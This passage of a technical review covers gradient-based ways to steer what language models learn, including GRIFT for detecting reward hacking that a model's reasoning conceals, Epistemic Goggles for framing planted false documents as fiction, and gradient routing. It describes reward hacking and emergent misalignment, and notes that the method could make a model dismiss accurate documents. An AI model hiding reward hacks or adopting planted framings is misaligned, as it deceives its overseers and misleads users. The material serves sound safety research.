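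Bach and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which limits the length of the gradient and keeps every sample. It lowered the attack rate only to 31.2%, and they conclude that the problem lies in particular samples, not only in the size of the updates. The comparison is not decisive, since clipping usually acts on the combined gradient of a batch and can't single out a sample. Selection adds 51% to the computation. Choosing the samples with the smallest gradients was even safer but made the models slightly worse at their tasks.

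The direction of a gradient can reveal more than its length. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use it to find reward hacking that a model's written reasoning conceals. Their method, GRIFT, adds small LoRA matrices to five layers and computes the gradient of each response with respect to them. It compresses this gradient into a shorter list of numbers, scales the list to length 1 and sorts all the resulting "fingerprints" into two clusters. A strong language model then inspects 16 responses near the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks. The score for a response is

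score = exp(−d_hack) / (exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest))

where d_hack and d_honest are the squared distances from its fingerprint to the two centres. If d_hack is 0.3 and d_honest is 0.9, the score is about 0.65, so the response is more likely to be a hack.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems that came with the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, and stopped before hacking took over. They collected the model's correct responses, used GRIFT to filter out likely hacks and finetuned the model on the rest. It then solved 37.1% of test problems without relying on the hint, compared with 32.0% after finetuning on a random selection of correct responses. A model trained without any hints reached 48.4%, so the filter recovered only part of the lost performance. GRIFT also becomes less accurate once more than 90% of the responses are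 hacks, because its clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which and When to Admit*, use gradients to improve accuracy on a mixture of tasks. Their method, GRADE, compares each sample's gradient g with the average gradient g_ref of a reference set from the same mixture:

score = g · g_ref

If g is (4, 2) and g_ref is (1, −3), the score is 4 × 1 + 2 × (−3) = −2. A training step of size 0.1 on this sample would raise the loss on the reference set by about 0.2, so the sample ranks low. Calculating a separate gradient for every sample takes a lot of compute, so GRADE estimates the score. It moves the parameters slightly in a random direction and multiplies the resulting change in the sample's loss by the change in the reference loss. On average, this product is proportional to the true score. GRADE repeats the scoring during training because a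 sample that helps early may not help later.

GRADE goes partly beyond filtering because it can also reject an entire optimiser step. Once the loss has levelled off, it skips any step for which the loss on the chosen samples is above its recent average. GRADE therefore controls when the model learns, but it never changes the direction of a gradient. Across three models, it was on average 0.99 percentage points more accurate than ordinary LoRA finetuning, and was the only method tested that improved all three. But when Cao and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, ordinary LoRA was only 0.15 points behind. Selecting samples without skipping steps did slightly worse than ordinary LoRA, so there is little evidence here that the gradient scores help by themselves.

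## How Epistemic Goggles rewrites the gradient

Unlike the selection methods above, Epistemic Goggles (Penman, July 2026) keeps every document and changes the update each one causes. The aim is to frame the content, for example as fiction, rather than to limit what the model learns.

To use Goggles, a developer finetunes a LoRA on documents without disclaimers, using the usual loss and optimiser. The only addition is a set of small networks called editors, one attached to each LoRA module, which compute corrections to the modules' gradients. The editors have already been trained, so only the LoRA changes. Penman uses Qwen3-8B, with a rank-16 module on every attention and feed-forward weight matrix.

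Anchor data bypass the editors and contribute their ordinary gradient. The developer therefore has to know which documents need the frame, just as they would have to know which ones to remove when filtering. If a false document is included in the anchor data by mistake, the model learns from it in the ordinary way.

### The correction for one document

For every token in a document, an editor takes three inputs:

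- the activation x that enters the layer, which is the model's internal representation of the token at that point
- the gradient g at the layer's output, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each number the layer puts out for this token
- a compressed version of B·A·x, which is what the LoRA currently adds to the layer's output

The first two are also used to compute the ordinary LoRA gradients. The third indicates how earlier training steps have changed the way the model processes this token. An editor processes each token separately, but it still gets information about the preceding text because the language model has already mixed that information into x.

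If G is the document's ordinary gradient for the LoRA and R is the correction, the update is

new LoRA = Adam(old LoRA, G + R)

In the earlier example with two parameters, G was (4, 2) and R was (−3, 1).

A real correction is much larger. If a layer's input has 4,096 numbers, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so an editor would have to produce 65,536 numbers per token to specify every entry separately. Penman's editors produce 48. Sixteen of them form a list p, with one number for each row. The other 32 form a list q, which a learned matrix V_A (the "palette") expands into 4,096 numbers, one for each column. The correction is the outer product of p and the expanded list, meaning that each entry is its row's number times its column's number. For example, the row numbers (1, −2) and the column numbers (0.5, 0, 1) give a matrix with the rows (0.5, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −2).

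The correction for A is the average over the document's tokens:

R_A = average of p·(V_A·q)ᵀ

The correction for B has the same form, with its own lists and a palette V_B that expands to the size of the layer's output. Averaging keeps the correction from growing with the length of the document. The palette limits an editor's corrections to A to combinations of the same 32 directions.

The last layer of the part that produces q starts with all zeros, so q and the correction are both zero, and finetuning through an untrained Goggles is the same as ordinary finetuning. The part that produces p starts with random values. If p and q both started at zero, neither part could be trained, because the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor. LoRA's starting values for A and B follow the same logic.

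### A teacher with the frame in its prompt

Nobody could write the right corrections by hand, but a prompted model can demonstrate the behaviour they should produce. With a disclaimer in its prompt, a model generally treats the document as false, even though finetuning on the same labelled document fails to teach it this (Negation Neglect). Penman therefore uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and puts the frame in its prompt. For the generic frame, the prompt says to treat the content as fictional. A more specific frame says that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planted the document to test whether a model would repeat false claims.

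The teacher answers questions about the claim and unrelated questions. The student is the original model with a LoRA that has trained through Goggles, and its prompt doesn't contain the frame. At each position in the teacher's answer, the training software compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

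KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens i of P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the question is whether Sheeran won the race, the only possible tokens are "Yes" and "No", and the teacher gives "Yes" a probability of 0.05. If the student gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, KL(student‖teacher) is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. If the student gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.8.

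With the order reversed, KL(teacher‖student) would be about 2.0 and 0.5 in these two cases. Penman puts the student first (reverse KL) because this heavily penalises the student for giving probability to continuations that are unlikely under the teacher. He hoped this would make the student commit to the framed answer instead of hedging. The choice was not critical. With the teacher first, three of four test results stayed within the margin of error and the dentist result improved, although the loss rose sharply mid-training before recovering.

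The full loss for the editors is

loss = KL on claim questions + λ × KL on unrelated questions

with λ set to 1. Without the second term, the editors could lower the loss by making the student dismiss everything as fiction. The teacher is not a perfect guide here. With the Redwood frame, it brought up the frame in about 3% of its answers to unrelated questions.

The teacher and the questions are needed only while training the editors. In-context distillation needs them again for every subject. Penman didn't run it on his 74 invented novelists and other entities because that would have taken about a thousand new questions.

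### Learning from finetuning runs

An editor's correction is good only if the finetuned model gives good answers, so training the editors requires finetuning many LoRAs. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of problem as two nested loops. In Penman's version, the inner loop finetunes a LoRA using the current editors. The outer loop compares the resulting student with the teacher and adjusts the editors.

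In principle, the outer loop could calculate how every correction in a run affected the final answers. This would require keeping the whole run in memory and working back through every step. The numbers can also become extremely large. Changing a parameter at one step changes the gradient at the next, which changes the parameter again, so the calculation multiplies one factor per step. If each factor were 1.2, an effect would be multiplied by about 1.7 over three steps and by more than 10²³ over 300.

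The usual remedy is truncated backpropagation, which works back through only a short window of steps. It saves memory, but according to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), its gradients are biased because they leave out part of what produced the outcome. The bias can be severe. Metz and colleagues used truncated backpropagation to tune Adam's learning rate for a small handwritten-digit classifier. They started close to the best value, but very short windows moved the learning rate away from it and made the results worse.

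Penman's inner loop runs in groups of 20 steps. The software first runs all 20 without tracking how they depend on the editors, saving the LoRA and optimiser states along the way. It then replays two windows of three steps each from the saved states, this time tracking the corrections. At the end of each window, it measures the student's KL divergence from the teacher and backpropagates to the editors. One window always covers the last three steps, so that training accounts for the group's end result. The other comes from earlier in the group, but never from the very start, because replaying from an optimiser with no history made training diverge.

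Even within a window, Penman simplifies the calculation by treating the document's own gradients as fixed numbers and ignoring how the corrections change Adam's running averages. An editor is therefore trained on how it moves the LoRA directly, but not on how that movement changes the document's gradient at the next step. This removes the multiplying factors that can explode, but increases the bias.

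The short windows can still train the editors for longer runs, because each window starts from a LoRA that has accumulated the effects of all earlier corrections. If these corrections have pushed the model too far, its answers at the end of the window differ from the teacher's, and the outer loop adjusts the editors to push less, or in another direction, when the LoRA is in such a state. This helps with long finetuning runs only if the inner loop includes long runs too.

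### Raising the length slowly

After each group of 20 inner steps, the software either continues with the same LoRA or starts a new one. A run can last any number of groups up to a cap, with each length equally likely. The cap stays at 1 for the first 50 outer steps, then rises by 1 every 20 outer steps until it reaches 15. The longest runs therefore have 300 inner steps and first become possible about halfway through the 700 outer steps.

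Penman arrived at this schedule after several failures.

| Starting cap | Outer steps per increase | Final cap planned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | No increase | 250 | KL on unrelated questions rises to about 25 and never recovers |
| 1 | About 1 | 250 | Diverges immediately |
| 1 | About 5 | 250 | Diverges immediately |
| 1 | 10 | 96 | Fails when the cap reaches 5 or 6 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | Stable for all 700 steps |

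Gradually lengthening the training runs has been used before in research on learned optimisers, networks that replace hand-written rules such as Adam. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, trained such networks on runs of 100 steps, then 200, 500 and 1,000. They argue that this avoids the long, chaotic runs that a barely trained optimiser produces. The same explanation probably applies to Goggles. A small error in a correction does little harm over 20 steps, but over thousands it can wreck the LoRA, and the editors then learn from a broken model's behaviour.

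Chen and colleagues lengthened the runs only when the validation loss stopped improving, whereas Penman's cap rises on a fixed schedule. An adaptive schedule might allow longer runs, but waiting longer before each increase may not be enough. When Penman let the cap rise above 15, both KL terms stayed low up to about 17, started to climb at 18 and were growing uncontrollably by 20. The published cap is therefore close to the limit of this training procedure. The Sheeran and dentist tests have 656 steps, more than twice as many as any run the editors trained on.

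The long tests also use a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is more standard than the inner loop's 5 × 10⁻⁴. Penman found that the frame fails to take hold if the test rate is lower than the training rate, and he says that Goggles seems to need some "pressure" to activate. Yet the frame does take hold in the long tests, probably because they run for more steps. With Adam, 656 steps at the lower rate allow the weights to move about three times as far as 20 steps at the higher one. A developer who wants a short finetuning run at a low learning rate might have to train new editors for it.

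### Training data and cost

The editors' training data consist of about 40,000 documents on 4,000 invented subjects. Each subject has a paragraph, five paraphrases of it and a few longer documents. Penman added four of the false-claim scenarios from the work on Negation Neglect, each with about 10,000 documents, and kept the Sheeran and dentist scenarios for testing.

The two sources differ in how long the inner loop stays on one subject. With the invented subjects, it moves to a new one every 20 steps, so the editors train on many subjects but only a handful of texts about each claim. With the existing scenarios, it stays on one subject for the whole run, which can last 300 steps, with every document repeating the same falsehood. These runs are closer to the long tests, but they cover only four subjects.

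Training takes about 190 GPU-hours per frame. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how many subjects need the same frame. For a single subject, in-context distillation probably takes less compute, since it needs only one set of questions and teacher answers.

### Descent from model editors

The idea of training a network to rewrite gradients comes from model editing, which usually aims to correct a fact in a finished model. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called MEND. In one example, a model still gives Theresa May as the British prime minister. The developer supplies the question and the new answer, "Boris Johnson", and computes the ordinary gradient for this pair. A small network then transforms the gradient into an update that should also change the answers to rephrased questions while leaving unrelated answers alone.

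The gradient for a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to transform directly. But for a single token, the gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output. MEND's network takes these two vectors, which have 20,000 entries in total, and produces two new ones, whose outer product is the update. Goggles takes the same two vectors but adds its outer product to the original gradient instead of replacing it.

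MEND's training loss also resembles Penman's. One term rewards the new answer to a rephrased question, and the other is a KL divergence between the original and edited models on unrelated inputs. Mitchell and colleagues reported that 88% of MEND's edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, succeeded, compared with 80% for ordinary finetuning. MEND also did about a quarter as much damage as finetuning to the model's predictions of other text. Training an editor took less than a day on one GPU, far less than training Goggles, though each MEND edit needed only one step.

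Penman names three differences between Goggles and this line of work. Later editors narrow the first two.

The first concerns what the developer supplies. MEND needs the desired answer, while Goggles needs only the document, because the frame comes from Goggles' own training. However, *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) had already trained an editor to work on the gradient of plain text. If the text says that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister, the edited model should be able to say when the prime minister was born. On questions whose answers did not appear in the new text, a one-billion-parameter model answered 22.4% correctly, compared with 12.7% for the next best editing method. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. So an editor can help a model use a text after training about as well as if the text were in its prompt, which is close to what Penman wants for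 frames. But PropMEND still teaches the model to accept the text, whereas Goggles changes the stance the model takes toward it.

Liu and colleagues also ran a second, more controlled test, in which the questions combined a new fact with what the model already knew about real-world entities, such as a country's currency. Accuracy was 64.0% when the editor's training had included the entities and relations, but only 17.7% when both were new, which is a reason for caution about new material. Penman's 4,000 subjects are partly meant to avoid such a drop.

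The second difference is that MEND applies one edit, while Goggles is trained to steer a whole finetuning run. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023) extended MEND's approach to as many as 16,384 edits, but making edits one after another is harder. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier editors tend to fail after about 100 successive edits, because they were trained on a model with fixed parameters and each edit moves the parameters further from that state. Its method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences of edits and still works after 20,000. *HiEdit* (2026) continues this work with the same decomposition of the gradient.

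*EMSEdit* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes several gradient steps for each edit. Two steps worked best overall. With more steps, the edits increasingly changed unrelated answers, and beyond some point performance dropped sharply. Goggles makes hundreds of corrections in a run, so it has more opportunity to cause this sort of damage. The long training runs are meant to prevent it.

Third, Goggles acts while the model is learning, whereas MEND and its successors repair a model after it has learned something wrong or outdated. Penman adds that Goggles transfers better because it applies its frame to any document, while a fact editor has to be given each edit. This slightly overstates the case for Goggles, because a trained MEND editor also handles facts that weren't in its training data, and Goggles still has to process each document. The advantage of Goggles is that nobody has to write down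 what the model should say instead.

### Which parts the method needs

Penman tested the design by removing or simplifying parts of it and retraining the editors. In the table, "diverged" means that the KL divergence from the teacher grew uncontrollably during the outer loop and the run produced no usable editors.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the inputs over the document before they reach the editor | Diverged |
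| Leave out the LoRA's current output | Diverged |
| Replace the editor's non-linear networks with a single linear map | Diverged |
| Keep all training runs to one group of 20 steps | Worked fairly well in short tests but broke the model in long ones |
| Reduce the palette from 32 directions to 1 | Trained stably but generalised poorly |

The first result suggests that different parts of a document need different corrections. An article about Sheeran's victory also contains true statements about Paris and grammatical words, and an editor that receives only an average can't separate these from the tokens that state the claim.

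The second result fits what happened to the early model editors when their models changed. Without the LoRA's current output, an editor has little information about how much framing earlier steps have already added, and it may keep pushing the student in the same direction after the student has reached the teacher's answers. The other two inputs also change as the LoRA trains, but apparently they don't provide enough information. Even the complete design has some trouble limiting its edits, since the LoRAs it trains develop unusually large weights.

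The failure of the linear version is harder to interpret. Penman takes it to show that non-linearity is important, but the change also makes the editor smaller and simpler, which could explain the failure instead. All three divergences are also hard to interpret because the training schedule suits the full design, and even that design diverges when the cap is slightly too high. A slower schedule might keep some of the simpler versions from diverging, so the tests show that these parts matter under this procedure, but not that every such editor needs them.

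Simplifying MEND did less harm than simplifying Goggles. On a small model, when Mitchell and colleagues had the editor rewrite only the output gradient and not the layer's input, success fell only from 0.86 to 0.80. Starting from random values instead of the unedited gradient reduced success much further, to 0.27, which supports Penman's decision to start at zero. Goggles may be more fragile because its errors build up over a run, while MEND has to get only one step right.

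The version trained only on 20-step runs gives the clearest evidence for this. In the 656-step Sheeran test, its model rejected the claim at first but gradually accepted it, and by the end only 15% of its answers treated the claim as false. Its scores on two general benchmarks fell to 0.12 and 0.04, so the damage went well beyond this one claim. The same editors had seemed reasonably good in the short tests, although not as good as those with the full training, so a developer who ran only short tests would have had little warning.

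The editors with a single palette direction kept the model's general abilities intact, but only 26% of answers about the invented novelists treated the content as false. One direction per module is apparently enough to push a model toward calling some things fictional, but not to do so reliably for new subjects. Penman suspects that the useful corrections still occupy only a few directions, in which case a palette of between 1 and 32 directions might work as well with fewer parameters.

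## What models trained through Goggles believe

The complete editors did far better than the cut-down versions. After training through a complete editor on documents that present false or invented claims as fact, Qwen3-8B treated the claims as false in at least three-quarters of its answers on every test set. Almost all of this evidence comes from direct questions about the claims, so it doesn't show how the models would use the information in other tasks.

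### The tests and the grading

Penman used the same four test sets as for the labelled documents, trained a new LoRA for each run and kept the editors frozen. In the two long runs, on the Sheeran story and the invented dentist, half of the anchor data came from Dolma, an open pretraining collection, and half from Tulu, a set of instructions with answers. This mixture simulates the situation of a developer who knows that some documents in a long training run are unreliable.

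In the short tests, each run trained on one paragraph about a single invented entity, such as a novelist, and five paraphrases of that paragraph. These runs have the same length, learning rate and format as one group of steps in the editors' training, so only the subjects are new. The long runs differ more in length, but their documents come from the same dataset as some of the editors' training data. It is therefore unclear how well the editors would handle text from an unrelated source, such as real news articles or forum posts.

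Every five steps, Penman saved the LoRA and had the model answer five questions about the claim. Each answer fell into one of four categories:

- it accepts the claim
- it is coherent and treats the claim as false
- it treats the claim as false and also names the source given in the frame
- it is incoherent

A model can accept a claim without repeating it. For example, making up opening hours for the dentist's practice counts as acceptance. Incoherent answers need their own category, because otherwise a broken model could score well just by failing to repeat the claim.

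GPT-5.5 graded the long runs with a separate rubric for each question, because a generic grading prompt missed indirect acceptance, such as a model listing Sheeran among the medallists without saying he had won gold. Penman spot-checked the grades by hand and with Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen, the weaker grader, may have counted too many answers as rejections in the short tests. But it gave models finetuned on plain or labelled documents scores of at most 0.12, so it can't have counted nearly every answer as a rejection.

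The final score for a long run is the average over the last 13 of its 132 saved versions, from step 600 to step 656. Each version answers the same five questions once, so the score is based on 65 answers from nearly identical models. A different set of five questions might have given a noticeably different score.

### Results for the two frames

The table compares the fiction frame with the frame that names Redwood Research as the source. It gives the share of answers that treated the content as false, whether or not they named a source.

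| Test set | Steps per run | Fiction frame | Redwood frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 656 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dentist | 656 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Novelists | 20 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Mixed entities | 20 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Penman reports that models trained through Goggles flag the content as fictional about 91% of the time, compared with 9% for models trained on labelled documents. The 91% seems to be an average over both frames, since the eight scores in the table average 0.916. (The paper's appendix gives 0.90 instead of 0.94 for the fiction frame on Sheeran, which would make the average 0.911.) The fiction frame alone averages 88%, which is still far above the 9%. It is the fairer comparison because the labels also marked the content only as untrue, without mentioning Redwood.

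Each test set counts equally in these averages, so the single dentist scenario has as much weight as all 50 mixed entities. The fiction frame also did worst on the dentist. Qwen had no earlier knowledge that could contradict the documents about either the dentist or the novelists, yet the frame scored 0.89 on the novelists. The lower score on the dentist could come from the longer run, the stricter grader or something particular to this scenario.

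Penman's margins of error come from repeating the finetuning with the same trained editors and the documents in a different order, so they don't show how much the results would change if he trained the editors again. That training diverges easily, so the results could vary considerably. The gap between 0.76 and 0.90 on the dentist might be due to the wording of the two frames or to chance, since there is only one set of editors for each. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Goggles or a reply to it by early December 2026.

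### When models name the source

The Redwood frame allows a more detailed test because it specifies where the documents came from. Ideally, the model would mention this origin when asked about the documents' claims and leave it out otherwise.

The models came fairly close to this. Nearly all answers to questions about whether the content was real named Redwood, but answers to ordinary factual questions usually corrected the claim without mentioning a source. The models named Redwood in 79% of the answers that rejected the dentist story and in 10% of those that rejected the Sheeran story. The dentist questions all concerned the invented content, while the Sheeran questions were more mixed. A model can also reject Sheeran's victory using facts it learned about the Olympics before finetuning, whereas the supposed planting of the documents is almost the only basis for rejecting the dentist story.

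Late in the runs, the models never named Redwood when answering neutral questions. They did better here than the teacher, which had occasionally brought up the frame where it didn't belong.

Penman thinks this pattern is consistent with a model that has learned the documents' status as a fact rather than merely repeating a phrase. But a teacher with the frame in its prompt would probably show much the same pattern, and the editors' training rewards students for answering like the teacher. The student may therefore use the source selectively because it has successfully imitated the teacher. It is still impressive that the imitation carries over to subjects for which the editors never had teacher answers.

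The attribution is also some evidence that the model learned from the documents, because a model that had learned nothing about the dentist would have no obvious reason to connect him with Redwood. A test of framing needs such evidence, but the four answer categories don't record whether a model can recount what a document said.

One possible reason is that the model has learned to say this about anything unfamiliar. This could be tested by asking the model trained on the dentist documents about an invented plumber it has never read about. If it says that Redwood planted the plumber too, the frame is not tied to the documents. Penman found that about 99% of the strength of the LoRAs' changes lay along a single direction. This is compatible with a general tendency, although a change along one direction can still depend on the input.

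The frame also doesn't have to be true. The Sheeran and dentist documents come from Mayne and colleagues' dataset, not from a Redwood evaluation, but the models still named Redwood. Someone could presumably use the same method to make a model treat accurate documents as fiction.

### In-context distillation

The main alternative to Goggles in Penman's tests is in-context distillation, which adds a loss term for matching a teacher's answers. Weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 for that term worked about equally well.

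On the dentist scenario, distillation scored 1.00, clearly better than Goggles with either frame. On the Sheeran scenario it scored 0.90, below the Redwood frame's 0.99. The fiction frame's Sheeran score is 0.90 in Penman's appendix and 0.94 in his main table. Overall, distillation did as well as Goggles or better on the two scenarios where Penman ran it.

Distillation had an advantage in these tests, however, because its student trained on the teacher's answers to questions about the same subject as the test questions, while the editors had never processed anything about Sheeran or the dentist. Goggles comes close to distillation despite this disadvantage, which counts in its favour.

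The same feature explains why distillation needs new questions for every subject. The ordinary loss on the documents keeps pushing the model toward their claims, and only the teacher's answers push it toward the frame. Training on answers about a dentist does little to make the model doubt the claims about a novelist. Penman thinks distillation would quite likely have worked on the invented novelists and other entities too if he had written questions about them.

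This is a drawback, but perhaps not a large one. In the standard form of context distillation, which *RoDeL* (2026) describes, a teacher with the document in its prompt generates the training data, and the student learns to give the same responses without the document. A language model would need little compute to write the thousand or so questions that Penman needed. The drawback would matter more for a large, varied collection in which nobody has listed the claims, because the questions have to cover everything that needs the frame.

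Some forms of distillation don't need questions. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) split each document at several points. For a split after the sixth sentence, the teacher reads the first six sentences and predicts the seventh, and the student has to match the teacher's predictions without reading those six. The student must therefore learn what the earlier sentences contained. Their method, DiSC, needs only one teacher forward pass and one student forward pass per document, and they tested it on Qwen3-8B and other models.

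DiSC teaches new knowledge, though, and would probably need changes to teach a fiction frame. Its targets are the document's own sentences. A teacher that treats an article about Sheeran's victory as fiction still predicts that the next sentence will continue the story, so its predictions would barely reflect the frame. Questions are useful because a model that treats the document as fiction answers them differently from one that doesn't.

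### Answers and deeper belief

Slocum and colleagues judge how deeply a model holds a claim by checking whether it uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally the way it represents things learned in ordinary training. Penman reports none of this evidence for the frames, so it isn't known whether a model trained through Goggles would still call the Sheeran story fiction if a user insisted it was true.

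These kinds of evidence can conflict. One of Slocum and colleagues' models, finetuned to accept an inverse cube law of gravity, used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A model trained through Goggles might call Sheeran's victory fictional when asked about it, but include him in a list of Olympic champions while writing code for a sports website. Penman's five questions per claim may not be varied enough to reveal such an inconsistency.

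Slocum and colleagues also tested models that had a false claim only in their prompt. These models used the claim in related tasks, but often gave it up in a debate. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, could distinguish such claims from real knowledge.

This gap matters more because of how the editors are trained. Their training uses questions about a claim and rewards answers that resemble the teacher's, and the main tests use the same sort of question about new subjects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a similar problem. In its experiments, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for acting on a planted fact without mentioning that the fact came from its prompt. The model improved on the measure of belief, but the paper warns that training a model to do well on the measure makes the measure harder to trust.

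The researchers therefore also looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates the activity of a middle layer into the words it makes more likely. They measured how strongly the lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" while the model produced its answer. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false fact in the prompt raised this signal well above its usual level. In the finetuned model, the signal was similar for false and true facts.

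This test would suit Goggles, since Penman used the same base model. If the fiction frame works as he hopes, the signal should rise when the model processes Sheeran's victory, even in a task where nobody asks whether Sheeran won. If the signal rises only when someone asks, or not at all, the model has probably learned a way of answering without changing how it represents the claim.

### Finetuning that pushes back

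Penman also says that the frame survives continued finetuning that pushes the model back toward the claim, whereas earlier interventions revert. His training curves support part of this. With Goggles, the share of answers that rejected the claim rose early and stayed high to the end of the long runs, without the drift that plain and labelled documents produced.

But in these runs the planted documents push the model toward the claim, and the editors correct the gradient of every one of them. The runs don't show how long the frame would last if someone later finetuned the model on the same documents without the editors.

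A direct test would be to train the model through Goggles, then switch the editors off and continue training on plain documents that assert the claim. If the model took many more steps to accept the claim than a model that had never trained through Goggles, the frame itself would be durable. This test would also allow a fairer comparison with the label-respecting solution that Mayne and colleagues found, which was eventually lost with further training.

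Another weakness is that the frame doesn't take hold in short runs at a lower learning rate. Penman says the lower rate also leaves the LoRA under-trained in those runs. He gives no separate scores that would show whether the model learns neither the claim nor the frame, or learns only the claim. The first outcome would do little harm, but in the second the developer would have taught the model a falsehood while relying on Goggles to prevent that.

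### Misaligned behaviour

Penman suggests that Goggles could let developers train models on examples of misaligned behaviour without the models adopting it. He has not tested this, and he calls it one of the big open questions about the method.

Behaviour is harder to frame than facts, because a model can describe an action as fictional or wrong and still perform it. The existing editors trained on documents about claims, and the teacher's answers concerned whether those claims were true. To keep a model from copying bad behaviour, the outer loop would probably need tasks in which the student could misbehave and the teacher demonstrates good behaviour. The editors would have to learn a correction for actions, which might differ considerably from the one for facts.

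A related experiment gives a reason for caution. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to protect Llama 3.3 70B Instruct against emergent misalignment before it learned to reward hack. They finetuned it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as helpful because it lets developers find and fix weaknesses in their training environments. The model then seemed to believe this. It said so when asked, applied the view in related tasks, defended it in debates and judged examples of its own hacking more favourably.

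Jose and Stastny next used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. The model still became broadly misaligned. On a combined scale where higher means more misaligned, the runs with the synthetic documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs that learned to hack without them. Inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment in the same setting.

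The documents taught the model a view that passed more demanding tests than Penman's frames have faced, but that view still failed to control what the model learned next. Jose and Stastny think this is because the model already connected cheating with being misaligned, and an existing connection is hard to override. When they used documents to create a new connection, between reward hacking and certain ethical views, later training did produce models with those views. Most of Penman's tests concern invented subjects, about which the model has no such connections. Known kinds of misbehaviour would be more like the cheating case, where the documents failed.

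The comparison is inexact because Jose and Stastny intervened only before the harmful training. Goggles would act on the gradients of the bad examples, so in that respect it is closer to inoculation prompting, which worked. A first experiment could finetune a model through Goggles on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, then check whether it writes insecure code and whether it gives misaligned answers on other topics.

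## Gradient routing in pretraining: removable parameters and imperfect labels

Gradient routing edits the gradient with a mask that the developer chooses by hand, whereas Goggles needs trained networks to compute its corrections. Developers use gradient routing to limit what the model knows. They reserve part of the network for unwanted content, use masks to make the model learn that content there, and delete that part after training. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024, and most of the evidence for it comes from models trained from scratch. Its main attraction is that it can still work when the developer has found only some of the unwanted texts, which is when filtering is weakest.

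### Masks on the backward pass

Cloud and colleagues give each connection in the network a weight for each training text and, in the backward pass, multiply the gradient passing through the connection by that weight. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a weight of 0 prevents the model from learning from the text through that connection. The forward pass doesn't use these weights, so they don't affect the predictions it computes.

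In their main language experiment, they added extra neurons to several layers of a 28-million-parameter model and trained it from scratch on simple children's stories. They treated stories containing words such as "tree" or "forest", a fifth of the data, as unwanted. On selected tokens in these stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. They then deleted the new neurons and briefly finetuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

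Cloud and colleagues also hid some labels and treated the unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories. With incomplete labels, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, before and after retraining. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the results depended heavily on what they routed, where and how strongly.

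In a larger model of 0.7 billion parameters, they routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons at first made the model worse at predicting all text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of finetuning on web pages, then retrained it on two documents about hazardous biology. Afterwards, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on hazardous biology, compared with 0.03 on web pages. The first figure was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But the repair used much more varied text than the retraining, which may explain part of the gap between hazardous biology and web pages.

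### Three classes of data

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and hidden units in every layer as forget parameters, and all other parameters are retain parameters. The developer labels a text as "forget" or "retain" only when confident, and leaves other texts unlabelled.

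| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters the text can update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole network | Gradients of retain parameters set to zero | Forget parameters only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Unchanged | All |
| Retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Unchanged | Retain parameters only |

Suppose the first parameter in the earlier two-parameter example is a retain parameter and the second is a forget parameter. The gradient (4, 2) becomes (0, 2) if the text has a forget label and stays (4, 2) if it has no label. If the text has a retain label, the second parameter is off during the forward pass, which changes the model's prediction and therefore the gradient, whose second entry is zero.

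The model has to predict the retain texts without the forget parameters, which prepares it for the deletion of those parameters. Cloud and colleagues had no such class of texts and finetuned the model afterwards to repair it. The developer needs to label only some of the harmless data. Shilov and colleagues used a quarter of it as retain texts in one experiment and a tenth in another.

### Why the position of the mask matters

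Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of activations, the values that pass between layers, while Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of the parameters themselves. Masking activation gradients lets some of the unwanted content leak into parameters that the developer will keep.

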